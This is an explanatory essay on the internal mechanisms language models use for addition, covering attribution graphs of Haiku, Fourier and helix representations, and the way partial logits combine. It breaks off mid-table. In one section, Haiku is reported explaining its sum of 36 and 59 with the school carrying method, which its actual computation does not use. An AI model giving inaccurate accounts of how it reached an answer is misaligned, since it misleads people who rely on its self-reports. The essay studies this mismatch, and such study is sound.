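Features also differ in precision. Some respond to an exact last digit, while others respond to an approximate range 2 to 50 numbers wide. Many patterns repeat every 10 or 100 numbers, and a few repeat every 2, 5, 25 or 50. Some odd features have little influence on the sums, including one that promotes numbers starting with 95 and another that promotes "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, multiples of 100, and 360.

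The plots revealed several mistakes in the researchers' first labels. For example, they had thought the feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5", because the texts where it was active tended to continue with a number ending in 5. Most of a model's other abilities can't be tested this thoroughly, so the labels for features involved in them probably contain similar mistakes that nobody has caught.

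### The route to 95

Early in the computation, separate features respond to the last digit, exact value and approximate size of each operand, 36 and 59. For 36, these features respond to the final 6, to 36 itself and to a value of roughly 30. Attention then carries this information to the "=" token, where the model does most of the remaining computation.

Ameisen and colleagues describe three paths from there, of low precision, moderate precision and ones-digit precision. The low- and moderate-precision paths both estimate the size of the sum, and Lindsey and colleagues treat them as one. Together they form the approximate-magnitude pathway:

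| Stage | Ones-digit pathway | Approximate-magnitude pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Add-function features | Add a number ending in 9 | Add a number near 57 |
| Lookup-table features | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | About 36 plus about 60; about 40 plus about 50 |
| Sum features | The sum ends in 5 | The sum is near 92 |

In the ones-digit pathway, the 9 at the end of 59 activates the feature for adding a number that ends in 9. This feature and the 6 at the end of 36 together activate the lookup-table feature for 6 plus 9, which then activates the feature for sums that end in 5. The tens digits don't affect this pathway, so 16+29 would activate the same lookup-table feature.

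The moderate-precision path runs from "add a number near 57" through "about 36 plus about 60" to "the sum is near 92". The low-precision path uses broader pairings, such as "about 40 plus about 50". Each label gives only the rough centre of a range, so 59 can activate both "near 57" and "about 60", and a sum of 95 counts as near 92.

The two pathways meet in a feature for sums that end in 95. For two numbers below 100, such a sum must be 95 or 195, and only 95 is near the estimate. The earlier features also affect the output directly. For instance, the lookup-table feature for 6 plus 9 raises the logits of numbers ending in 5. Almost no features represent the complete answer before the last few layers.

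The diagram doesn't include the school method's step of carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. Haiku estimates the sum from the approximate values of both numbers, so the estimate already includes most of what their last digits add.

### Why addition needs lookup-table features

It might seem simpler for a feature to read both operands and respond directly to their sum. A unit that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold can't do this for an exact sum. Suppose the first operand *a* contributes an amount *u*(*a*), the second operand *b* contributes *v*(*b*), and *c* is a constant. The unit's input is

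*p*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*) + *c*

and the unit fires when *p* is above zero. To detect "the sum is 5", it has to fire for 1+4 and for 2+3. Adding the inputs for these two sums gives

*p*(1, 4) + *p*(2, 3) = *u*(1) + *u*(2) + *v*(3) + *v*(4) + 2*c* = *p*(1, 3) + *p*(2, 4)

The right-hand side contains the same terms paired differently. If both values on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive, so the unit also fires for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, which equal 4 and 6. No choice of *u*, *v* and *c* avoids this. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, because the four sums are the corners of a parallelogram (here a square) on the operand plot.

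The constraint also applies to last digits. A unit that fires for both 6+9 and 7+8 must also fire for 6+8 or 7+9, and neither of those sums ends in 5. The constraint also rules out a one-step detector for sums near 92, because a unit that fires for 30+62 and 60+32 must also fire for 30+32 or 60+62. A single unit can still detect a one-sided condition, such as a sum above 90, because 60+62 also meets that condition.

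A lookup-table feature avoids the problem by responding to only one pair of digits. For example, if a first operand ending in 6 and a second operand ending in 9 each contribute 1, and everything else contributes 0, a feature with a threshold of 1.5 fires only when both are present. A later "ends in 5" feature can then take input from the features for 6 and 9, 7 and 8, 1 and 4, and the other pairs of digits that produce a 5. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, the model has in effect memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have.

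Ameisen and colleagues say lookup-table features are needed because neurons and transcoder features both apply a threshold to a sum of inputs. Neurons in the Llama models, however, multiply two values computed from their inputs. If one value equals the sum of the two numbers being added minus 4, and the other equals 6 minus that sum, their product is positive only when the sum is 5, so one such neuron could detect that sum in a single step. In a model with neurons of this type, some lookup-table features may reflect the limits of the transcoder, whose features cannot multiply.

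### Suppressing parts of the pathways

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to a negative value, recalculated the affected MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and let the rest of the model run normally with its original attention patterns.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the rest of the ones-digit pathway weakened, including the features for "6 plus 9", "ends in 5" and "ends in 95". The approximate-magnitude pathway stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 with high confidence. The 9 seems to have replaced the missing 6, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

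That explanation predicts 92 when the final 9 of 59 is suppressed, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The answer of 98 also doesn't quite fit the label "near 92", because the closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88. The estimate may be centred a little higher, or other features may help determine the tens digit. The two results do support a separation between the pathways, since the last digit changed both times while the answer stayed in the nineties.

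Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either operand weakened the approximate lookup-table features and the "near 92" feature, but did not affect the ones-digit pathway. Later in the computation, suppressing the lookup-table feature for 6 plus 9 spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing "the sum ends in 95" spread them over a wider range, perhaps because the "near 92" feature was still active.

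### The same connections across many sums

The graph for 36+59 covers one sum. To see whether its connections belong to a general system, Ameisen and colleagues calculated weights between features that do not depend on any prompt. The weight from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*V* = (sum of the vectors that *s* writes to the layers before *t*) · (the pattern that *t* detects)

Across millions of features, many of these weights are meaningless. All features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums.

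The connections Haiku uses for 36+59 are part of a wider pattern. The lookup-table feature for 6 plus 9 connects to sum features for 95 and for other endings such as 15, 25 and 35, and which of them becomes active probably depends on the magnitude features. The "add a number ending in 9" feature connects to lookup-table features for many other digits, such as 9 plus 9 and 0 plus 9. The "sum ends in 5" feature also receives input from the features for 8 plus 7 and 4 plus 1. Among the magnitude features, "about 36 plus about 60" receives input from both "add a number near 62" and "add a number near 57".

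The researchers also published a browsable map of 2,931 addition features in the 18-layer model. This smaller model has the same families of features as Haiku, but they are less precise, which may explain its occasional errors. Most connections make sense given the operand plots of the features they link, so Ameisen and colleagues call the network a "graph of heuristics", extending the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found. The individual rules are similar, but in the graph, simple rules about the operands feed into more complex rules about the sum.

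### "6 plus 9" in journals and star tables

The lookup-table feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict the minute an observation ends. Earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and this one began at minute 6, so the model predicts minute 45. The feature is also active in a table of business costs that rise by nearly $9,000 a row. The cost after $26,880 is $35,820, and the feature presumably helps because 26 and 9 make 35.

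In one academic citation, the model has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. The attribution graph for this prediction contains five features that also appear in the simple sums. They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

The researchers tested this case by replacing the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Because 9 plus 9 ends in 8, this was the expected change, which makes the test more specific than one that only lowers the probability of the right answer. The lookup-table feature had little direct influence on the prediction and worked mainly through later sum features. It remains largely unexplained what triggers the addition and how the model finds 1959,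 which the text never mentions.

Sometimes the result of an addition is only a step towards the answer. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 plus 5 promote "9" as an output, as they would for a simple sum. Other features respond to the type of expression and indicate that a multiplication is still to come. Together with these, the 4-plus-5 features also activate the features that lead to 27. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this may be a general strategy, in which a few lookup-table features do the basic calculation and the context determines how the model uses the result, though their evidence for it here is a single graph.

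### The model's explanation of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. The model described the school method, including the carried 1. The attribution graph for its answer of 95 contained the same operand, add-function, lookup-table and sum features as before.

The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 and keep the 5. But the carried 1 and the separate addition of the tens digits do not appear in the graph, and the explanation leaves out the estimate near 92. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, which does not force a model's explanations to agree with its methods. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, while it learns to do arithmetic through whatever adjustments make its predictions more accurate.

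The error can occur without any intent to mislead, because the model wrote its explanation after the answer and may have no access to the computation that produced the 95. The example is also a single exchange about a sum the model solved in one step. When a model writes out the digits and carries before it answers, those steps become part of its input and can affect the result.

### What the graphs leave out

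Because the researchers fix the attention patterns in advance, a graph can show what information reaches "=" but not why the attention heads moved it there. This is a modest limitation for addition, since experiments on Llama-3-8B had already found a small number of heads that copy the operands, and the calculation takes place mainly in the MLPs. It is a much greater limitation for tasks such as multiple-choice questions, where the interesting part is how the model chooses what to attend to. Later tools partly address this. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that include attention features and are available for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

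The transcoder also misses part of what the MLPs do, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7% on Haiku. This figure comes from general text, so the error on two-digit sums could be smaller or larger. The error nodes could in principle contain another mechanism, even some form of carrying. Such a mechanism is unlikely to dominate, because interventions on the known features change the answer so strongly.

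Grouping the features introduces a different kind of uncertainty. The researchers chose the groups by judgement because no automatic method they tried captured all the groups they needed. For the biology paper, they fixed the groups and labels before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. The papers still present selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

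The interventions were stronger than an ordinary ablation. The text of the methods paper describes setting features to the negative of their original value, while the chart of results for this sum gives a factor of minus two. The researchers say they often had to overshoot like this to change an answer, probably because the features capture each mechanism incompletely. A negative value removes the information that an operand ends in 6 and also pushes the model away from it, into a state that may never occur on a real sum. This could be one reason for an answer as strange as 91.

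Some of the internal effects were also almost guaranteed. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature must weaken the features it feeds directly, because the graph's connections come from the same weights. Effects several steps later are more informative, and the model's answers are the most informative. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' predictions of how much a feature influences later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing it. However, the differences between the imitation and the real model grew over many layers.

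### Replications in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have studied open models instead. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reviewed the first replications. Several teams had rebuilt the method for models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B and reproduced many of the original findings, including intermediate steps in questions about state capitals. The replications mostly tested the method, and few dealt with addition.

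Arora and colleagues repeated the state-capital study without a transcoder. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found small sets of neurons that represent intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activity. Neurons can therefore reveal the same kind of step as Anthropic's features, though this is evidence about the method, not the addition pathways.

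*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) helps explain why neurons and transcoders can give similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features whose input pattern and output vector both closely match those of a single neuron. In the later layers of the 13 open transcoders they examined, such features accounted for a large share of feature activity, often more than half. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, the features that reappeared were mostly of this type. The others varied much more between training runs, so a feature without a matching neuron is weaker evidence about the model.

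Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the open model Gemma 3 4B by replacing the full MLP output with the output of only the most active neurons, adjusted by a trained linear correction. This replacement reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what a transcoder learns seems irrelevant to the model's behaviour, so a feature's presence in a graph isn't enough to show that the model relies on it.

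The lookup-table step is the part of this account of addition most open to doubt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not the shape in which the model stores it. They give the example of addition, where other research suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs show separate lookup-table features for different combinations of operands. A smooth rule that covers all sums could look like a table once a transcoder divides it into pieces, and a graph of one sum would not show whether the model uses a rule or a table.

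## Are the partial mechanisms one trigonometric method in disguise?

A model could add numbers using trigonometry instead of a lookup table. It would store each number as a position on several circles and add two numbers by adding their angles, much as a clock hand that starts at 9 and moves forward 4 hours ends at 1. Neurons for even numbers, last digits and ranges might then be parts of this single method.

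### Adding angles

A wave with period *T* repeats every *T* numbers. Two such waves, cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*), place the number *n* on a circle. On the circle with period 10, adding 1 moves the position by 36°, so 6, 36 and 156 all sit at 216°. The position gives only the last digit. A feature that varies as such a wave along the number line is called a Fourier feature.

A network that stores sines and cosines can add two angles *x* and *y* with the identities

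cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

Researchers first saw this in tiny networks trained only on modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) summarizes the history. A 2022 study found that one-layer transformers could solve new modular addition problems once they had arranged the numbers in circles. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues proposed that such a network adds the numbers' angles on these circles, and Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock.

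Zhong and colleagues also found networks that use a variant, the Pizza. Such a network adds the two points on the circle, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them:

cos *x* + cos *y* = 2 cos((*x* − *y*)/2) cos((*x* + *y*)/2)

The MLP then has to double the half-angle. The first cosine on the right weakens the signal as the two points get further apart, and the signal vanishes when they are directly opposite each other on the circle. So even one-layer networks trained on the same simple task can learn different methods, and a large model trained on text could well combine several.

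### Long waves for size, short waves for residues

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for waves in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.74% of new sums right. The results therefore describe a model trained specifically on addition. Without that training, GPT-2 XL got 8% of small sums right in the tests by Baeumel and colleagues.

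One prompt was "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". The researchers applied the logit lens to each layer's output and split the resulting logits into waves. The MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers. The attention output in layer 40 consists mainly of waves with periods 5 and 10, and many MLPs give higher logits to numbers near 108. When the researchers added up only the five strongest waves in the final logits, the sum peaked at 108.

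The long waves only have to be high in the region around 108, because the short waves separate 108 from its neighbours. A wave with period 520, for example, has such a broad peak that training can hardly place it exactly on 108.

To test this, the researchers filtered either the long or the short waves out of the layers' outputs. Periods of about 10 or less counted as short. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

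| Filtered layers | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

When the MLPs lost their long waves, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When attention lost its short waves, the errors were smaller than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out residues. The evidence is strong for size but weaker for residues. GPT-2 XL still got 78.4% of sums right when attention contributed no short waves, and accuracy fell to 27.1% only when the MLPs contributed none either, so the MLPs evidently do much of the work on residues too. In Llama-3-8B, the late MLPs can finish a sum without any attention, so the division of labour in GPT-2 XL may not hold in other models.

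The waves come from the original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on sums alone, it had no short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 small, also trained from scratch, reached only 54%. When the researchers gave it number vectors from a text-trained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

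The researchers also examined models without fine-tuning. With four solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J and Phi-2 showed waves with similar periods in their last 15 layers. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 always were. This fits the wave account, but any model with a separate ones-digit pathway would tend to make the same errors, even without waves.

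### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models without fine-tuning them. They tested each model on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with an introductory sentence in the prompt. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They focused on GPT-J because its neurons are simpler.

They began with the residual stream at the number tokens after the first layer. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. There was also a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay almost in a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spring, and the researchers extended this to four circles that share one line:

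**h**(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*)

*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here **h**(*a*) is the model's vector for the number *a*, and *C* contains the direction in the residual stream for each of the nine terms. The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight terms contribute. To find *C*, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress the vectors to the 100 dimensions in which they vary most. They then fitted the nine terms by linear regression and converted the result back to the original number of dimensions.

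Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. They were wary of long periods but kept period 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. Period 2 showed up clearly when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361. Later tests supported including it, because they found many neurons that respond to it.

The main test was a form of activation patching. The researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first operand, replaced that operand's vector with the helix for *a*, and measured how much the logit of *a*+*b* rose. They did the same with the real vector for *a* and with three other approximations. The table shows the average rise over 100 pairs of prompts, at the best layer for each method:

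| Inserted vector | Rise in the logit of *a*+*b* |
|---|---|
| The real vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine strongest PCA dimensions | 6.13 |
| Powers of *a* up to *a*⁹ | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real vector, and did better than PCA with the same number of dimensions. It worked about as well for numbers left out of the fitting. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no useful effect. Removing the helix from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the entire vector, which is good evidence that GPT-J uses these waves when it adds.

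Circles probably help because adding along a line requires great precision. The line that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's number vectors explained 99.7% of the variation along it. For answers up to 100, adding positions on this line gave the right result less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

The helix is a less complete description for other tasks. It worked almost as well as the real vector for subtracting 23, with a rise of 7.05 against 7.45. But PCA did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0. GPT-J's number vectors apparently contain other structure that the model uses for these tasks.

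### Working out 36+59 on four circles

On the Clock account, the model works on all the circles in parallel:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The model doesn't have to carry a 1, because the period-100 circle adds the full numbers. That circle would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 180° on the period-2 circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that this is why the model also uses circles with shorter periods, but calls the question somewhat open.

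To see how the circles could pick out an answer, suppose that each one adds an equally strong wave to the logits, with a peak at every number that has the right residue:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π(*c* − 95)/*T*), summed over *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The correct answer, 95, scores 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only 1.1, but 85 and 105 score 3.8, because they differ from 95 only on the largest circle. The number 195 also scores 4, so the model would need the linear term or a longer wave to rule it out.

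The equal weights are a simplification, but GPT-J does make this kind of error. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether a lost carry could explain the answers that were 10 too low. If it did, the last digits of the operands should add up to 10 or more unusually often in those cases, but they found no significant sign of this. They suspect that the model reads the answer from the helix imperfectly and is biased towards smaller numbers.

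### The step nobody has isolated

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two operands to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. At some layers, the nine-term helix for *a*+*b* reproduced the effect of the last position's vector better than 27 PCA dimensions did.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. They modelled each neuron's input, before the damping function, as

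*N*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *c*ₜ *t* + Σ *c*ₜ,ₚ cos(2π(*t* − *d*ₜ,ₚ)/*P*)

where *t* stands in turn for *a*, *b* and *a*+*b*, *P* is one of the four periods, and the values of *c* and *d* are fitted for each neuron. They put these fitted inputs in place of the real ones and fixed all other neurons at their averages. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mostly on the waves for *a* and *b*, and later neurons mostly on the waves for *a*+*b*.

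This shows what goes into the MLPs and what comes out, but not how the MLPs compute the output. The Clock identities require the model to multiply cos *x* by cos *y*. A neuron in GPT-J can only add up its inputs and apply a fixed function to the total, so several neurons would have to approximate the product together. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they do, but could not isolate this computation. A lookup table could also take in two helices and produce a third.

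The case is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. The helix works well for its operands, but the helix for the sum fits the last position less well than in the other two models. The researchers suspect that Llama uses additional methods, perhaps because its neurons can multiply. In a blog post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni says language models probably combine several algorithms. Models that split numbers into digits must need something more, such as a circle for each digit.

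### How accurately models store numbers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergent Evolution* that a strong wave in a model's number vectors doesn't guarantee that the residue is readable. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) directly tested how much information about a number is in its embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. They tested Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

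Each model has only one embedding per number, so a probe cannot be trained and tested on different examples of the same number. The researchers instead trained their probes on most of the numbers from 0 to 999 and tested them on the rest. A probe based on waves identified the unseen numbers almost perfectly in most models, and consistently did better than probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic scale or binary digits. It failed completely on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, as a valid probe should.

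In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The researchers adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the wave pattern and left the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the probe performs poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. It might build the waves in its first layers, or it might not need them. A follow-up paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), left out models above 30 billion parameters, so it did not settle this question.

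Štefánik and colleagues found that the same wave periods dominate the number embeddings of all the models they compared. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one of the middle layers could also read most of the others. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, the researchers pushed its internal vector towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the wrong multiplications and up to 42% of the wrong divisions. The corrections show that later layers respond to the pattern, but the method isn't a way to improve a model because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

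Their results also cast doubt on one part of Zhou and colleagues' account. Using the logit lens, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL seemed to get within 10 of the answer first and then improve its estimate layer by layer. With the wave probe, Štefánik and colleagues could read the exact sum earlier than such a gradual process would suggest. They studied different models, but some of the apparent refinement may just be the model converting a sum it has already computed into a format that the logit lens can decode.

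### Months, hours and the 28 addition neurons

Feucht and colleagues' study of months, weekdays and hours provides the strongest link between waves and individual neurons. To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8, even though it arranges the months in a ring of twelve and could move halfway round it. At the last position, the researchers could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18.

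The researchers trained probes on ordinary sums and found waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 when the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. To test whether the model uses these waves, they changed them to those of another sum. In a question about four months after March, for example, they could replace the pattern for 7 with the pattern for 6, which should change the answer from July to June. Across all the tasks, these changes generally moved probability to the intended answer.

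However, the researchers had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, so Goodfire, the company where several of them work, calls the evidence "compelling, but incomplete". At their normal strength, the waves may not be enough to override the other information that later layers use.

In a more natural test, Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sum from the August question into an addition prompt. This raised the probability of 14 but also, wrongly, that of 114, which has the same position as 14 on all six circles. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit for months because month questions never require it.

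The 28 neurons that do most of the adding in layer 18 form separate clusters. As the sum increases, each cluster's activity repeats with one of the six periods, and the cluster writes to the circle with the same period. For example, when the question is what time it is four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, which leaves remainder 2 after division by 5. Each neuron in the period-5 cluster adds an arrow whose length depends on its activity, and the arrows add up to one that points to 2 on the circle, so no single neuron has to represent the 2.

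Llama's neurons multiply two values, which may be how the model computes part of the Clock identities. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one value from the starting point and the other from the number to be added. Neuron 8887, for example, has one value that responds to hours divisible by 5 and another that responds to additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. But in ordinary sums, both values in all 28 neurons depend on both operands, so the identities are harder to recognise.

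These 28 neurons are a selected group, and the researchers think they missed some with longer periods. Most of the thousands of important neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in a very similar model could still work differently.

### Slices of waves or separate rules?

Neuron 8887 fits both descriptions. It resembles an entry in a lookup table, for a remainder of 0 plus a remainder of 1, and it also contributes to a wave with period 5. A small calculation shows why this is no coincidence. Suppose a neuron receives the input

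cos(2π(*a* − 6)/10) + cos(2π(*b* − 9)/10)

and fires only when the total is above 1.9. If *a* ends in 6 and *b* ends in 9, the total is 2. If either digit is off by one, the total is at most 1.81 and the neuron stays silent. It therefore behaves exactly like the lookup-table feature for 6 plus 9, though its input consists of nothing but two waves. Similarly, a neuron that reads a single period-100 wave with its peak at a sum of 95, and fires when the wave is above 0.9, responds to sums from 88 to 102. Nikankin and colleagues would call that a range heuristic.

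Ameisen and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their features in Haiku as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, and note that some resemble the neurons in GPT-J. They also acknowledge that there may be a simpler way to divide up the computation than the one their transcoder produced.

But a model that uses waves to represent numbers could still add them with a table. Once the neuron in the example has fired, its output indicates that the operands end in 6 and 9 but no longer encodes the angle. If later layers handle each pair separately, "lookup table" describes the method better than "adding angles". In the wave account, by contrast, the activity of many neurons adds up to an angle, and no single pair has a special role.

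Some features and neurons also fit the waves badly. Ameisen and colleagues say that their features for numbers starting with 9 or with 95 cannot be described in Fourier terms. A feature that groups 95 with 950 to 959 reflects how people write numbers, and no short repeating pattern produces that group. In the study by Nikankin and colleagues, neuron 3168 of layer 30 responds to results near 5, and the tokens it promotes most include "5", "05" and "005", three ways of writing the same value. Their multiplication neuron for multiples of 13 is periodic, but 13 is not one of the helix's periods.

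The wave account is informative only where a few waves are enough, because a thousand waves can reproduce any function of the numbers from 0 to 999 exactly. A few waves can approximate "starts with 9" among two-digit answers, since it just means the range from 90 to 99. A few are also nearly enough for GPT-J's operands. The fitted neuron inputs retain 75% of the original performance, so other mechanisms may play a larger part there.

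For small sums, waves describe well how models store numbers, and heuristics describe well when individual neurons fire, so the two accounts are compatible. The evidence for a single trigonometric method of adding is much weaker, because nobody in these studies has traced the angles through the MLPs on ordinary sums. The comparison is also uneven, since the fullest case for the Clock comes from GPT-J and the clearest lookup tables come from Haiku. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the Llama neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study look unlike those they themselves found in GPT-J.

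Researchers could better distinguish the accounts by removing the units that respond to 6 plus 9 in one open model and testing it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. If the model uses a table, the errors should occur mostly in sums with those last digits, and 7 plus 8 should be unaffected even though its answer also ends in 5. If the units jointly encode an angle, removing them should shift the answer slightly for many pairs of digits, most of all for pairs close to 6 and 9.

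A second test would gradually rotate the first operand's position on the period-10 circle from 6 towards 7. If the model adds angles, the sum's angle should turn by the same amount at every step, whatever the second operand is. If the model uses a lookup table, the sum should stay near one answer and then switch to the next, or the signal should fade in between. The disputed "starts with 9" features allow a simpler test. A feature based on a period-100 wave should also respond to sums from 190 to 199, while one based on the written digits should not respond to those but should respond to sums in the 900s.

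## How do partial results combine into one answer?

Whether a model's partial results are waves or entries in a table, they all have to lead to a single choice of token. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the model's output step is linear, apart from a rescaling that multiplies all contributions by the same factor. The logit of a number *n* is therefore a sum of separate contributions:

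*z*(*n*) = *z*₁(*n*) + *z*₂(*n*) + *z*₃(*n*) + …

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, so adding logits multiplies odds:

P(95) / P(94) = exp(*z*₁(95) − *z*₁(94)) × exp(*z*₂(95) − *z*₂(94)) × …

Suppose that 94 and 95 start out equally probable, and ten neurons each raise the logit of 95 by 0.5 more than the logit of 94. One neuron alone would make 95 about 1.6 times as probable as 94, but all ten together make it about 148 times as probable.

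Neurons that also promote wrong answers do little harm if they promote different ones. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found that the neuron in Llama-3-8B that responds to results near 5 also promotes 948 and 891. But 948 still scores far below the correct answer unless many other active neurons promote it too.

### An earlier parallel in factual recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) described the same kind of combination for facts in *Summing Up The Facts*, before most of the work on addition. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the logits of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others read from "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, mostly regardless of the subject. Both groups therefore raise Italy's logit. Some heads do both jobs, and the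 MLPs raise the logits of countries in general.

The heads that read the subject don't adapt much to the question. When the question is about Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raises the score for "basketball". This doesn't have to lead to a wrong answer, because the heads that read the question don't raise that score.

Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components independently raise the logit of the correct answer, the components differ in which other answers they raise, and their effects reinforce each other on the correct one. No component has to rank the correct answer first. They illustrate this with an imaginary model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit of "true" for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and the logit of "false" is always 1.5. For 12, the logit of "true" is 2, so the model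 answers "true". For 8 or 9, it is only 1, so the model answers "false". The probability of "true" for 12 is just 62%, but multiplying all the logits by ten would raise it to over 99%.

The study suggests two reasons why models might favour this approach. Several short chains of steps may be easier to learn than one long chain, and support for wrong answers does little harm as long as the correct answer scores well above them. Both reasons are speculative, and the facts in the study came from a small, hand-written set.

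### 36+59 with invented numbers

The same rule can produce 95 from a rough estimate and a last digit. Suppose that the approximate-magnitude pathway adds −(*n* − 92)²/10 to the logit of each number *n*, which gives a broad bump with its peak at 92. The ones-digit pathway adds 6 to every number that ends in 5. If the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 199, some of the results are as follows (all the logits are invented):

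| Answer | Rough estimate | Last digit | Total logit | Probability |
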